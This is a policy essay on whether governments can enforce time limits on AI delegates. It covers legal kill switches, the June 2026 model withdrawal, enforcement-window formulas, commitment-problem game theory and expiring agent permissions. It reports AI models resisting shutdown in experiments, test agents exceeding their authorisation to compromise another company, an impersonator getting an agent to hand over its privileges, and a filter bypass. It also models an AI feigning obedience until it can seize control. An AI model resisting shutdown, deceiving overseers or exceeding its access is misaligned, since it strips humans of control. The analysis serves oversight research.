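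A legislature in such a country might have to decide whether to let the authority of the AI that runs its tax system lapse. It has the legal power to do so, but the AI brings in the government's money, and the officials who once did the job have retired. Citizens who want the AI gone can't put much pressure on the legislature, because a strike by people without jobs does no damage. The farmers and townspeople in the earlier example could now resist together and still fail, since the ruler no longer needs their taxes. Medieval kings had a mild version of this problem once they relied on the money from mortmain licences.

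Kulveit and colleagues argue that redistributing the income from AI, the obvious remedy, would give the state more leverage over people who live on its payments, while those people lose leverage over the state.

Enforcement would keep working if the enforcer had an alternative it could switch to. Jackson could stop using Biddle's bank because there were state banks to take the deposits. To be able to end an AI's authority, a government needs people or other systems that can take over the AI's work. The people need to practice that work regularly, because reviewing the AI's decisions isn't enough to maintain the skill of making them. Kulveit and colleagues also want governments to measure the problem, for example by tracking AI's share of the economy and how many major corporate decisions AI systems make. They admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

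Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises them for treating technology as the driver of history. He says their feedback loops all make matters worse and hardly anyone in their account resists. He thinks people respond to expectations as well as events. A bank can fail because its customers believe it will, and the expectation of very powerful AI could likewise set off political conflict long before the AI exists. If so, people might resist while governments still need their work and taxes.

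This objection is a good reason to doubt that gradual disempowerment is likely, but a weaker reason to doubt that the mechanism could work. Kulveit and colleagues consider whether people would notice and organise. They answer that companies would use their growing wealth to influence politics and public opinion, and that AI-assisted surveillance could make protest less effective. Jedlička's own list of social forces includes people's attachment to AI, which could lead them to defend a delegate whose term had expired.

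The comparison with rentier states isn't decisive either. Norway has earned enormous sums from oil since the 1970s and is still a democracy. It is only a partial counterexample, because it was already a democracy when it found the oil, and Norwegians still work and pay taxes. But it suggests that good institutions can survive a large source of income that doesn't depend on most citizens.

### Why an AI delegate might stay within reach

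A sceptic could argue that an AI delegate would still depend on physical infrastructure and the people who maintain it. AI systems run on chips, which need electricity, cooling and repair. Jedlička doubts that technology is destiny, but he expects that physical and energy limits will almost certainly apply to future systems. The largest data centres use as much electricity as a city. They are very hard to hide and can't be moved quickly, so they suit forfeiture about as well as a medieval field did. People still make the chips and repair the power lines, so even a delegate that had defeated every court in the country would need their work until machines could replace them.

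An AI needs computing power to run, which is a serious problem for any claim that it could escape all control. But this helps an enforcer only if the enforcer controls the supply and can cut it off without doing too much harm to others, since the same data centre may serve hospitals and banks. Smaller programs can also run on ordinary computers, which are much easier to hide.

Institutions will also have their own AI. In three of the four games that Engels and colleagues studied, all except Backdoor Code, greater general ability helped the overseer more than it helped the model trying to get past it. A regulator with good AI tools might therefore keep up with a delegate that would have baffled its human staff, if it could trust the tools.

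Intelligence doesn't turn directly into power. In Engels and colleagues' model, more intelligence stops improving a player's skill at a task beyond some point. Two superintelligent players at noughts and crosses, for example, will draw every game. Some of the work of enforcing a time limit is similar. A clerk can refuse all payments after 31 December without being cleverer than the customer, although she does have to resist being talked out of it. Biddle understood credit far better than Jackson did, but that didn't win him the votes he needed to save his bank.

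These points count most against the routes that require an AI to be stronger or cleverer than everyone else, and much less against dependence. A government that can't collect taxes without an AI will find it very hard to switch the AI off, even if it is no more intelligent than the clerks it replaced.

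## Who can legally stop an AI system today?

At the end of 2026, some person or company still controls the computers an AI system runs on and can turn it off. It is less clear who has the legal power to make them do so. In *The Law of Stop*, Perez (2026), a law professor at Bar-Ilan University in Israel, thinks the phrase "kill switch" misleads lawmakers, because a switch is little use until the law settles who may press it and when. He asks four questions about any arrangement for stopping a machine: what can technically be interrupted, who may order the interruption, what evidence justifies it, and whose knowledge counts.

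His simplest case is an escalator. The button stops the whole machine, anyone may press it, and it takes no expertise to see that somebody is in trouble. Even this safeguard can fail. In February 2026 Steven McCluskey fell at the bottom of an escalator in a station near Boston, and his shirt tightened around his throat. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes before a transit employee stopped the machine, and he died ten days later. The transit authority then ran a campaign reminding passengers about the buttons. When the same escalator trapped another rider in July, someone stopped it within about two minutes.

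A chemical plant is harder to stop, because cutting the power at once can cause an explosion. Trained staff have to shut it down in a set order, and the worker who first notices the danger may not be one of them. After a refinery fire in 2012, California required refineries to let any employee recommend a shutdown and to let the operator in charge of the unit order one.

A stopped train endangers the train behind it. Under the Metropolitan Railway's rules of 1898, the guard of a stranded train had to walk back at least three-quarters of a mile, laying small explosive charges on the rail. A driver who set one off had to stop, and if no further signal followed, he had to assume danger. Without a signal, the default was to stop, much as a charter ends on its set date unless somebody renews it.

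The table condenses Perez's comparison of these older machines with AI agents.

| Question | Escalator | Chemical plant | AI agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| What can be interrupted? | The whole machine, at once | The process, in a set order | One part at a time, while others may keep running |
| Who may order it? | Anyone present | Qualified operators, regulators and courts | The developer, the company using it and the infrastructure operator, each for its own part |
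| On what evidence? | A visible accident | Readings that cross a threshold fixed in advance | Mostly the company's own judgement, from records the system might corrupt |
| Whose knowledge counts? | Any bystander's | Certified experts' and officials' | Pieces held by developer, deployer and users, with no procedure for combining them |

An AI agent is also the only one of these machines that might act to prevent itself from being stopped, as some models have done in experiments.

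### The withdrawal of two models in June 2026

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. It was the same model as Claude Mythos 5, but with filters that sent requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model. Only a small group of cyber-defenders and infrastructure firms could use Mythos 5. Three days after the release, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, including those who worked for Anthropic. Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. Perez cites an Axios report that the company had ninety minutes to comply.

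The directive's effect was clear, but its legal basis and the evidence for it were open to dispute. The government has not published the directive or stated its legal basis, beyond describing it as an export control and citing national security. An executive order on advanced AI, signed a week earlier, expressly stated that it did not authorise compulsory approval of new models. The evidence for the directive was a demonstrated method of bypassing Fable's filters. Anthropic replied that the method was narrow and already known, and that other public models could do similar things. It agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but wanted a statute to set out the process. Access returned in stages, ending on 1 July, after Anthropic had trained a new filter to block the bypass.

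The order worked because a company within officials' reach operated the models. Officials didn't have to find, understand or outwit the software. Mythos 5's skill at breaking into computers made no difference, because the order went to Anthropic's managers, who had American offices, staff and customers to lose, much as the East India Company's directors had houses in England. Anthropic also still controlled access to the models. If it had published their *weights*, the numbers that make up a trained model, people could have kept running their own copies, and the order would have achieved much less.

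Technical limits also made the suspension broader than the US government had asked for. It was complete rather than partial, and it cut off American users whom the order did not cover.

That same month, OpenAI delayed the release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request, though it objected. Perez traces the government's leverage to voluntary agreements. A company can leave such an agreement if it is willing to annoy the government.

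### Revoking authority and removing access

Anthropic could end its users' permission and access together because it ran the service. An AI delegate's permission and access can end at different times. Suppose a lender lets an AI agent approve loans until 31 December. The agent's legal authority lapses that day, but if nobody has cancelled its digital keys, it can still approve a loan on 2 January and the money will leave the account. Because of apparent authority, the lender may have to honour the loan. If instead the board forgets to set an end date and an engineer cancels the keys on 30 December, the agent keeps its authority indefinitely but can't use it.

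Access matters more for stopping the agent because, as Perez explains, a language model only produces output. When it "sends" an email, it writes a request, and a separate piece of ordinary software that holds the account's password carries the request out. Someone can stop that software by cancelling a password, closing an account or cutting a connection, whatever the model writes. A model's refusal to shut down has no effect unless a program executes it, so stopping the agent depends on who controls that program's permissions.

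Several companies may be legally able to stop a deployed agent. The developer can cut off the model, the business using it can close the agent's accounts, and the cloud provider can shut down the servers, but each controls only part of the system. Stopping the agent doesn't cancel tasks it has already scheduled or recall instructions it has sent, so a careful enforcer has to find and cancel each one.

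An agent's access can also exceed its authority. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing acted outside their authorisation and compromised the systems of another company, Hugging Face.

An agent can also give up its powers to someone with no right to demand them. Perez describes a case from a study of agents on a messaging platform, in which a stranger changed his display name to match that of an agent's owner. On his instructions, the agent shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrative privileges. Unless there is a check on who is giving a stop command, an outsider can end a delegate's term early and perhaps take over its powers.

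Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) argue in *Law at the Speed of AI* that existing software standards can show that an agent has technical permission to enter a system, but not who is legally responsible for it or whether anyone validly gave it authority. To link authority to access, they propose a public register that ties every agent to a legal person, along with legal terms that software can check each time the agent acts. In principle, revoking an agent's authority would then also block its next action, which is presumably why they call revocation a "legal kill switch". However, the block would work only on systems that consult the register. They list participants outside the framework among its limits and leave empirical testing as an open question.

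### What governments may order

Perez surveyed forty instruments of AI governance from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam, including international agreements and companies' own policies. Seven contain binding requirements about stopping. None fully explains how to coordinate a stop, what records to preserve, or when the system may restart. The count depends on which forty documents he chose, so it doesn't measure how much of the world's AI the law can reach. Perez also found that no American law or order written for AI gives anyone the power to halt a system that is already running.

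American officials therefore rely on powers written for other purposes, as they did in June. Some of these powers are strong. The Federal Aviation Administration grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019, days after its second crash and before anyone had established the cause. It let the aircraft fly again only after the makers and airlines had a set list of corrections to make. California suspended the permits of Cruise, a driverless taxi company, after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian in 2023. But each of these regulators covers a single industry.

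The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer-protection law, can go further and order a company to destroy a model. In 2021 it ordered Everalbum, a photo-storage company, to delete a face-recognition model and the face data after finding that the company had trained the model on customers' pictures without proper consent. This is about as close as American law has come to permanently ending an AI system. But a model's weights are easy to copy, and the Commission relied on the company's sworn statement as proof that it had deleted them.

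Courts can also act, but usually only after the harm and only if somebody sues. On 16 November 2026 California sued OpenAI, alleging that it had endangered the public by developing and testing highly capable models without adequate safeguards. Judges can also block a government order to stop. In 2010, after the Deepwater Horizon disaster, the Interior Department ordered a six-month halt to deepwater drilling. A federal court blocked the order because the department had treated every rig as equally dangerous. The department withdrew it and issued another with the same effect.

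The European Commission has had more direct power since 2 August 2026, but only over general-purpose models, the kind that underlie chatbots and most agents. It can demand documents from a model's provider and evaluate the model. Under Article 93 of the EU AI Act, it can then formally request that the provider comply with the Act, reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A provider that refuses risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

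The Act separately requires high-risk systems, such as those that sort job applicants, to have a "stop" button or something similar. An amendment that took effect in July postponed this duty to December 2027 at the earliest. Perez objects that the Act doesn't specify who may order a halt, on what evidence, or how operation may resume. His objection seems weaker for general-purpose models, where the Commission clearly has the authority to act. But the Commission also has to work through a provider, and a company with large European sales would worry about the Commission's fines much more than an anonymous one with none.

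### The AI Kill Switch Act

US Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July 2026. It would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to slow or shut down an AI system. The bill would apply to a system whose training used more than $100 million of computing, if its operator offers it to outside users and earns at least $500 million a year from it.

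According to Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*, the act would require companies to keep the ability to refuse new requests, block accounts, reduce computing power, disable particular capabilities or shut the model down. An order would have to be proportionate to the danger. The company, not the government, would carry it out, and would have to preserve the weights and records and let officials verify what it had done. The triggers include ten deaths or $100 million in damage from unintended conduct, and a system that sabotages a shutdown instruction or hides its actions from monitors.

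Those last two triggers describe an AI that is resisting its operator, which is where the bill's method is weakest. Officials would learn of an incident from a report that the company has up to fifteen days to file. Penalties of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order give the company a strong reason to obey, but they would not deter the AI or help a company that could no longer stop it. The bill's best chance of preventing this is the earlier duty to keep a working means of shutdown.

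The bill also has gaps before a model is released. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), a covered incident must happen outside "red-teaming or other structured testing", and the bill covers only systems offered to third parties. It would not cover a company's most capable model if that model were still being tested and not yet on sale.

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, makes a broader complaint in Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026). He thinks the government is "very unlikely" to be able to use such a law quickly enough in an emergency. He also fears that companies would do only what the official standard requires instead of competing on safety. His first point is plausible for an attack that lasts minutes, but much weaker for an end date set in advance.

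In late November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the session ends in early January. If that fails, someone will have to introduce it again. Its prospects may improve, since Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026) and Lieu joins the House Democratic leadership in January. The law firm Crowell & Moring sees interest in such measures from both parties, but calls the scope and timing of any law uncertain while a Republican holds the White House (*Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026).

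### How often anyone stops a harmful system

Perez also studied what happens in practice when an AI system does harm, using the May 2026 version of the AI Incident Database, which held 1,480 reported incidents going back to 2003. He used 80 of them to develop his questions, then had two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, independently answer the questions for the other 1,400.

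The models first filtered out incidents in which AI was not central to the harm, leaving 1,213. They then labeled each one by what had stopped the system: an automatic cutoff, a private company's decision, a platform or cloud provider, a court, a government agency, or nothing. They also labeled whether a stop would have been feasible and, if no stop existed, whether the missing element was technical or legal.

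In about 80 per cent of the incidents, nothing stopped the system.

The two models gave the same answer about what had stopped it in 80 per cent of cases, which sounds better than it is. Most incidents had no stop, so two coders who mostly guessed "nothing" would often agree. A statistic called Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

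Perez reports a kappa of 0.46 for this question, which implies that chance alone would have produced agreement in about 63 per cent of cases. The models' agreement was therefore a little under halfway between chance and perfect agreement. On feasibility they agreed 60 per cent of the time, with a kappa of 0.32, or about a third of the way. His claims about what was missing are therefore less reliable than his claim about how often a stop occurred.

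He used rules to settle the models' disagreements and judged the hard cases himself. He registered the rules, under embargo, with an online research archive before applying them to the whole set, which limits his freedom to pick convenient answers. But he wrote the rules after both models had finished and after looking at their disagreements on 200 incidents. Two models trained on much the same text could also make the same mistakes, and comparing their answers wouldn't reveal those mistakes.

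The 80 per cent can include incidents that nobody tried to stop, such as a fake video that deceives people for an afternoon, so it doesn't measure how often attempts to stop AI fail. The database also contains only publicly reported cases. It probably under-represents successful stops, because there is nothing to report when an employee turns off a faulty program before it does any damage.

With deepfakes, fraud and biased risk scores, somebody usually had a practical way to intervene but no clear legal authority to use it. With vehicles, robots and other systems that acted autonomously, the technical means to intervene were mostly missing. Perez counts self-driving cars and patrolling robots as agentic, and agentic incidents of any kind were rare, so we can infer little from the second finding about software that approves loans or runs a tax office.

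More autonomous systems were also more likely to be stopped, perhaps because a car that hits someone attracts attention at once, whereas a biased score can go unnoticed for years. When a system wasn't stopped, the usual reason was that nobody had built the means or created the authority to stop it. Less often, people had the power to stop it but didn't use it, or stopping it was impossible in principle.

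## How early must a time limit take effect to be enforceable?

The Commerce Department was able to stop two of Anthropic's models in June 2026 because a company within its reach was running them. If officials set an end date several years ahead, someone within their reach must still be running the AI when that date arrives. Judges and legislators faced a similar problem when two rich men tried to leave fortunes that would keep growing for generations.

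### Trusts that might outgrow the economy

Peter Thellusson, a London merchant and financier, died in 1797. His will directed that most of his estate, and all the income it earned, should accumulate unspent until the last of nine male descendants alive at his death had died. The oldest male descendant would then get everything. *The Lurking Rule Against Accumulations of Income* (Sitkoff, 2005) reports a well-known estimate that £600,000 would grow to between £19 million and £38.4 million.

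The family sued. The Lord Chancellor called the plan "unkind and illiberal" but upheld it in 1799, and the House of Lords agreed in 1805. The gift was certain to vest when the last of the nine died, so it satisfied the rule against perpetuities. By then, Parliament had passed the Accumulations Act of 1800, which limited how long new funds like Thellusson's could accumulate income, for example to 21 years after the owner's death.

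The Act did not apply to Thellusson's own will, so his fund kept accumulating until his grandson Charles died in 1856. By then it held less than £1 million, which implies growth of under 0.9 per cent a year. Sitkoff blames the costs of running a trust under court supervision, and laws that steered trustees towards mortgages and bonds. Benjamin Franklin's two charitable funds, of £1,000 each, also did poorly. After two centuries the Boston fund had less than $5 million and the Philadelphia fund less than half that. In 2009 Parliament abolished the restriction on accumulation for most new private trusts.

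Jonathan Holdeen, a New York lawyer, was more ambitious. He thought governments should fund themselves from investment income instead of taxes, and he chose to test this in Pennsylvania because he expected its courts to be friendlier than New York's. He made about 186 trust agreements with his daughters and friends, according to the United States Tax Court's *Estate of Holdeen v. Commissioner* (1975). One of them, from 1945, was to run until 2444. The Unitarians, a liberal religious denomination, would receive one five-hundredth of the income in the first year, two five-hundredths in the second, and so on. The trustees would reinvest the rest, and Pennsylvania would eventually get the whole fund.

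Holdeen put about $2.8 million into his trusts. A magazine article reposted on the blog A Farmer in Ohio (2011) gives forecasts of $2.5 quadrillion for one trust and $424 trillion for another. A third was to pay a small college in 2936. Marginal Revolution's *The magic of compound interest?* (2011) reprints a 1961 *New York Times* warning that this gift "could ultimately shatter the nation's financial structure."

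Mises Wire's *The Future of Freedom Fund and the “Unimaginable Power” of the Holdeen Trusts* describes how the plan ended, quoting a 1996 newspaper account. The tax authorities attacked the plan as a tax dodge and lost. In 1971 the Unitarians sued for all the income. Their lawyers argued that the trusts would eventually absorb all the world's money and give Holdeen's descendants, who would remain in charge, unimaginable power. A Philadelphia judge ruled for the Unitarians in 1977. The trusts had grown to more than $20 million, and about $1 million a year has gone to the denomination since. Some of it funds a programme in India that works with women, Dalits and landless labourers, according to UU World, the denomination's magazine.

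Pennsylvania appealed because it wanted the money that had already accumulated. It argued that a court could stop the accumulation only from the date of the ruling. Roberts (1979), in *Trust of Holdeen*, wrote for the state's supreme court that the instruction to accumulate had been void since the day Holdeen created each trust. He quoted the Philadelphia judge's view that such a scheme "cannot 'become' unreasonable in duration". The written term of five hundred years was itself too long, so nobody had to prove that the fund had done harm or predict its size. The trustees also appealed, hoping to keep a reduced version of the scheme. The court dismissed their appeal because wanting to keep a trust going did not give a trustee the right to appeal.

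The judges stopped Holdeen's plan about thirty years into a 500-year term, when the fund was still far too small to prevent anyone from intervening. Acting that early took very little effort. But Parliament had also acted early, in response to a will that turned out to be harmless.

### When the delegate overtakes the enforcer

Holdeen's forecasts left out the growth of everything else. Marginal Revolution points out that a fund could be enormous in the twenty-ninth century and still be small compared with the economy, unless its returns exceed economic growth over the long run. The same comparison gives a rough date for an AI delegate. Let E be the enforcer's capacity to end the delegate's authority, and let A be the delegate's capacity to carry on anyway. If they start at E₀ and A₀ and grow at steady continuous rates g and r, then after t years

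E = E₀e^(gt) and A = A₀e^(rt)

The delegate catches up when the two are equal, which means that E₀/A₀ = e^((r − g)t). Taking logarithms of both sides gives the crossing time:

t* = ln(E₀/A₀) / (r − g)

This applies only if r is greater than g, because otherwise the delegate never catches up. The *enforcement window* is the period before t*, when the enforcer is still strong enough to end the delegate's authority.

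The window for enforcing a time limit on a trust is usually very long. A fund that starts at one-millionth the size of the economy and grows two percentage points a year faster would take about 690 years to match it. An AI delegate might grow much faster than such a fund. The table assumes the enforcer's capacity doubles every 20 years.

| Enforcer's lead today | Delegate's capacity doubles every | Years until the lead falls to tenfold | Years until the delegate catches up |
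|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 times | Year | 7.0 | 10.5 |
| 10,000 times | Year | 10.5 | 14.0 |
| 1,000 times | Four months | 2.3 | 3.4 |
| 10,000 times | Four months | 3.4 | 4.5 |

A thousandfold lead is only about ten doublings. If the delegate's capacity doubles every year, making the lead ten times larger delays the crossing by just 3.5 years. The growth rates matter more. If the enforcer's capacity doubled every two years instead of every 20, the crossing in the first row would move from 10.5 years to about 20.

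An enforcer has to act before the crossing to be safe, because enforcement takes time. If a government needs two years to train the people who will take over an AI's work, it has to start at least two years before the crossing. It would also want some margin, so the table shows when the lead falls to tenfold. Under the faster assumption, a five-year term would end after the delegate had caught up. A twenty-year term, like the Second Bank's charter, would be too long in every row.

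All these numbers are assumptions, and there is no agreed single measure of power to replace them. Counting soldiers would have been misleading for the East India Company, and it would miss the power of an AI that a government depends on too much to dismiss. Steady exponential growth is also a guess. The formula is still useful for showing how soon a fast-growing delegate could close a large lead.

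Unlike a trust, an AI delegate does not grow just because time passes. Its capacity rises mostly when its developer installs a better model, or when people give it more money, access or responsibility. So r is partly a matter of choice. A legislature could make the crossing happen much later by keeping its delegate on the model it originally approved, but that delegate would become increasingly outdated as companies and rival governments upgraded theirs.

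### Why a promise to leave later may be worthless

Suppose people know they will soon be unable to enforce the limit but want to keep the AI for now. They might let it continue in return for a promise to step down later. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon explained why such a bargain can fail between countries. War destroys lives and property, so both sides would usually prefer some settlement to fighting. A declining country may attack anyway, because its rising rival cannot commit to not demanding more once it is stronger. This is the *commitment problem*. Robert Powell argued in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) that it underlies several causes of war that had seemed unrelated, and that large, rapid shifts in power produce it.

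Imagine two years in which control is worth 100 a year. Humans have control now. A contest costs each side 10, and whoever wins it keeps control from then on. If the humans act now, they win with probability 0.9, so acting is worth

0.9 × 200 − 10 = 170

If the humans wait, they get at most 100 in the first year. Suppose their chance of winning a fight has fallen to 0.1 by the second year. The AI could then expect 0.9 × 100 − 10 = 80 from fighting, so it will not settle for less. That leaves the humans at most 20 in the second year, for a total of at most 120.

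The AI would expect only 0.1 × 200 − 10 = 10 from a contest in the first year, so it would prefer to avoid one. It could offer to take just 20 in the second year, leaving the humans with 180, and both would do better than by fighting. But in the second year the AI could get 80 by breaking its promise, and nobody would be strong enough to stop it. The humans can foresee this, so they force a contest in the first year, even though it wastes 20 between the two sides.

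A smaller shift in power changes the answer. If the humans' chance of winning falls only to 0.7, a contest in the second year is worth 20 to the AI, so the humans can keep as much as 80 and waiting is worth up to 180. In general, if their chance in the second year is *p*, waiting is worth at most 110 + 100*p* for any *p* up to 0.9. They should certainly act now if they expect *p* to be below 0.6.

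A slow decline has its own danger, which we can see by extending the example to three years. Suppose the humans' chance falls from 0.9 to 0.7 and then to 0.3. If they look only one year ahead, they may well wait both times, because acting is worth 170 and waiting as much as 180 in the first year, and 130 and as much as 140 in the second. Over all three years, however, acting at the start is worth 260, while waiting until the end is worth at most 240. People who handed work to an AI a little at a time could make this mistake every year without any single decision looking reckless.

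### Acting before anyone has refused

The example assumes that the AI wants control and will fight for it if it expects to gain by fighting. An AI that stops when its term ends creates no commitment problem, and the humans would be better off leaving it in place until then. But they may not be able to tell which kind of AI they have. An AI that would resist later has a good reason to cooperate while its chance of winning is one in ten, so several years of obedience during the enforcement window are weak evidence about what it would do afterwards. An open refusal would be much stronger evidence, but it is most likely when the humans can no longer do much about it.

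We can adapt the figures to show how much doubt would justify acting. Suppose waiting is worth the full 200 if the AI would leave when told and at most 120 if it would resist, while ending its authority now is worth 170 in either case, because people lose its work even if it leaves willingly. Acting is then the better choice once the chance of resistance exceeds 37.5 per cent, though at that threshold there is still a 62.5 per cent chance that the AI would have left when told.

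David Collingridge described a more general form of this dilemma in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). People can change a technology easily when it is new, but they don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, changing it is slow and expensive.

An end date fixed at the start makes the dilemma less severe. Roberts could condemn the term for its length alone, without finding that Holdeen's trustees were dangerous. A legislature could likewise give every AI delegate a term that ends well inside the window, regardless of its behavior, so that no one would have to accuse a delegate of anything to end its authority. But the legislature would still have to estimate when the window closes, and people would lose the work of the many AIs that would have caused no trouble.

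### Short terms with a vote on renewal

A legislature could grant the AI authority for a year at a time and vote on each renewal. This keeps the shift in power during each term small. A small shift made waiting reasonable when the humans' chance fell only to 0.7. Each renewal also gives officials a chance to practice taking the work back.

Short terms don't change when the crossing happens, though. The delegate in the first row of the table catches up after 10.5 years, so a one-year renewal at the end of the tenth year would carry it past the crossing. Legislators might think that renewal was a formality, because the AI had behaved well through nine earlier ones. They need to ask whether they will still be able to remove it when the new term ends. By that test, the last safe renewal comes at the end of the ninth year, or earlier if they want a margin.

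*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) considers a fixed term followed by a renewal vote, but for a treaty that restricts AI development rather than for an AI delegate. The main advantage of a fixed term is that everyone can verify when it has ended. Fixed terms also have plenty of precedent, and governments could use one as a stopgap while they work out something better. But AI developers who expected the treaty to lapse could spend its final months preparing to race ahead, and the renewal vote would give lobbyists an obvious target.

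The expiry of an AI's mandate ends the AI's authority instead of freeing AI companies from a limit, but both objections still apply. A delegate that expected to lose the vote would know exactly how long it had to prepare, and one that expected a close vote would know whom to persuade, as Biddle and the East India Company did.

An AI whose term must be renewed every year is a poor choice for managing a forest or a pension fund. The government also has to keep paying for a replacement it may never use.

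### Restricting AI while states still can

Another approach is to stop any AI from becoming too powerful for a time limit to be enforced. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes a coalition led by the United States and China to do this. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, who wrote it, work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone. Under the agreement, nobody could train a model using more than 10²⁴ calculations, and anyone using more than 10²² would need approval and monitoring. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from 2025, used about four times the upper limit. People could keep using existing AI systems.

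The coalition would enforce this through chips. Training an advanced model takes thousands of specialised chips from a few suppliers, so governments could trace new ones as they leave the factory and use intelligence agencies to find the rest. Nobody would be allowed to keep more than the equivalent of 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site. The coalition would also restrict research into better training methods, which make a model of a given size more capable.

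Scher and colleagues argue that governments have a limited time to set up this kind of enforcement. The longer they wait, the more chips spread, the more suppliers there may be, and the more likely AI systems are to speed up AI research themselves. Scher and colleagues think the agreement would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it today, but that later advances could defeat it. They also think a country acting alone would gain little. If the United States paused, a Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If both countries paused, someone else might catch up in perhaps a couple of years.

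They admit that the political will doesn't exist, and that the agreement would give up useful technology, expose secrets to inspectors, impose costs on industry and create some openings for authoritarian governments. They argue that these sacrifices are justified because even a 10 per cent chance of human extinction is unacceptable. That argument depends heavily on the estimate. Parliament also acted on a frightening forecast in 1800, but it gave up almost nothing, whereas a halt to AI development might delay medical treatments and economic growth for decades. A reader who thinks the chance of catastrophe is one in ten thousand, or doubts that the agreement would hold, could reasonably reject it.

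Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, separate the ability to halt dangerous AI work from the decision to halt it. They want governments to build an "Off Switch" before anyone agrees that a halt is necessary. The switch would consist of the laws, institutions and monitoring needed to halt this work everywhere. Building it early is a better answer to the dilemma about evidence, because governments could extend the enforcement window now and judge the danger later. But whoever controlled the switch would have great power over everyone else, and Barnett and Scher rate the risk of locking in bad political conditions as medium under this plan.

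Barnett and Scher also describe a world in which countries slow one another's AI projects by threatening sabotage. Each country fears what its rival will do once the rival is ahead, which is the commitment problem between states. They expect AI development to be slower in that world, but they rate the risk of war as high.

An agreement of this kind is itself an attempt by people alive now to bind people later. Finke surveyed treaties on nuclear and biological weapons, naval forces and the environment, and found that none specified conditions under which the whole treaty would end. He recommends a fixed first term for an AI treaty, during which a new organisation would work out when development could safely resume. Countries could withdraw during that term in extraordinary circumstances. He suggests they give four months' notice, roughly the time it took to complete the fastest-built large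 AI data centre so far. He assumes that the treaty's members can't physically stop each other, so the main penalty for breaking it would be a damaged reputation.

Even a successful agreement would not stop governments from becoming dependent on the AI systems that already exist.

### Giving an AI something to lose

*AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), by law professor Peter Salib and philosopher Simon Goldstein, instead proposes letting AI systems make contracts, hold property and sue people who wrong them. Under present law, an AI owns nothing, and its owner may switch it off or retrain it at will. An AI with its own goals would therefore expect to lose everything if humans acted against it first, and humans would have similar fears about the AI. So each side has a reason to strike first, although both would be better off at peace. With these rights, both sides could profit from a long series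 of small exchanges, and either would lose the remaining gains by attacking.

If this worked, the limit would be self-enforcing. An AI that lost its office on 31 December but kept its savings and its right to find other work would have less reason to fight for the office, just as the East India Company's shareholders had less reason to fight because their dividend was guaranteed.

We can test the proposal on the two-year example, with the humans' chance of winning falling to 0.1. Suppose trade between humans and the AI would raise the value of the second year from 100 to 200, and a contest would destroy the extra 100. The AI can still get 80 by fighting, so the humans can offer it 90 and keep 110. Waiting is then worth 210 to them, compared with 170 for acting immediately. The AI has no reason to break this bargain later, because it would get less by fighting.

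This solution depends on how much the trade is worth. Waiting can be as good as acting now only if trading with humans adds at least 50 to the second year. If it added only 10, the humans could keep at most 30, and they would do better to act now. A very capable AI might find little that people could usefully do for it. Economists would reply that, by *comparative advantage*, even someone who is better at everything can gain by leaving some tasks to others, because their own time is limited. But an AI that can easily copy itself has less need to save time than a person does. Comparative advantage also shows only that trading is better than working alone, and the AI might do better still by seizing the farms and power stations.

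Humans also have a commitment problem. A legislature that grants property rights to AI systems this year can repeal them next year, and an AI that expects a repeal still has a reason to strike first. The promise to keep those rights would be more believable if many people and companies depended on contracts with AI systems, since they would lose money from a repeal and would lobby against it. But they would also have a reason to oppose ending an AI's authority on time.

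Property rights could also make the crossing happen sooner. An AI that owns what it earns can reinvest it for as long as it keeps running, and unlike Holdeen's trustees, it could spend the money on more computing power for itself. Legislators could limit how much an AI may save, as Parliament limited accumulation in 1800. A lower limit would slow the AI's growth, but it would also leave the AI with less to lose if it defied the time limit.

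## Can the end date be built into the AI or its hardware?

In an earlier example, a lender's AI agent lost its authority to approve loans on 31 December but could still approve one on 2 January, because nobody had cancelled its digital keys. Engineers could prevent this by building the end date into the keys or into the chips that run the AI. They could also try to build it into the AI's goals, so that it would stop even if it were strong enough to continue. Building it into keys or chips is much closer to existing technology.

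### Permissions that expire

Racioppi (2026), in *Mandato*, describes software that would have stopped the January loan. The lender signs a digital document that names the agent, the tools it may use, any limits on their use (such as a maximum loan) and the dates when the permission begins and ends. The agent can reach the lender's systems only through a *proxy*, a program that checks each request against the document. The proxy passes on the request if it is made on 30 December but refuses it on 2 January, because the permission has expired. It also refuses if there is no document or if it can't verify the signature.

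The proxy follows fixed rules and doesn't consult a language model, so the agent can't persuade it to make an exception. An agent may hand some of its permissions to another agent, but only for the same period or a shorter one. Similarly, under English land law, a tenant for life without special powers could not grant a lease that lasted beyond his death.

Racioppi is still building the system, and has published a plan for testing it but no results. The system would cover only what is behind the proxy, so it would not affect money the agent already held elsewhere. Somebody at the lender could also sign a new document on 1 January. An agent that wanted to continue would have to persuade that person, or be so useful that they signed without thinking about it.

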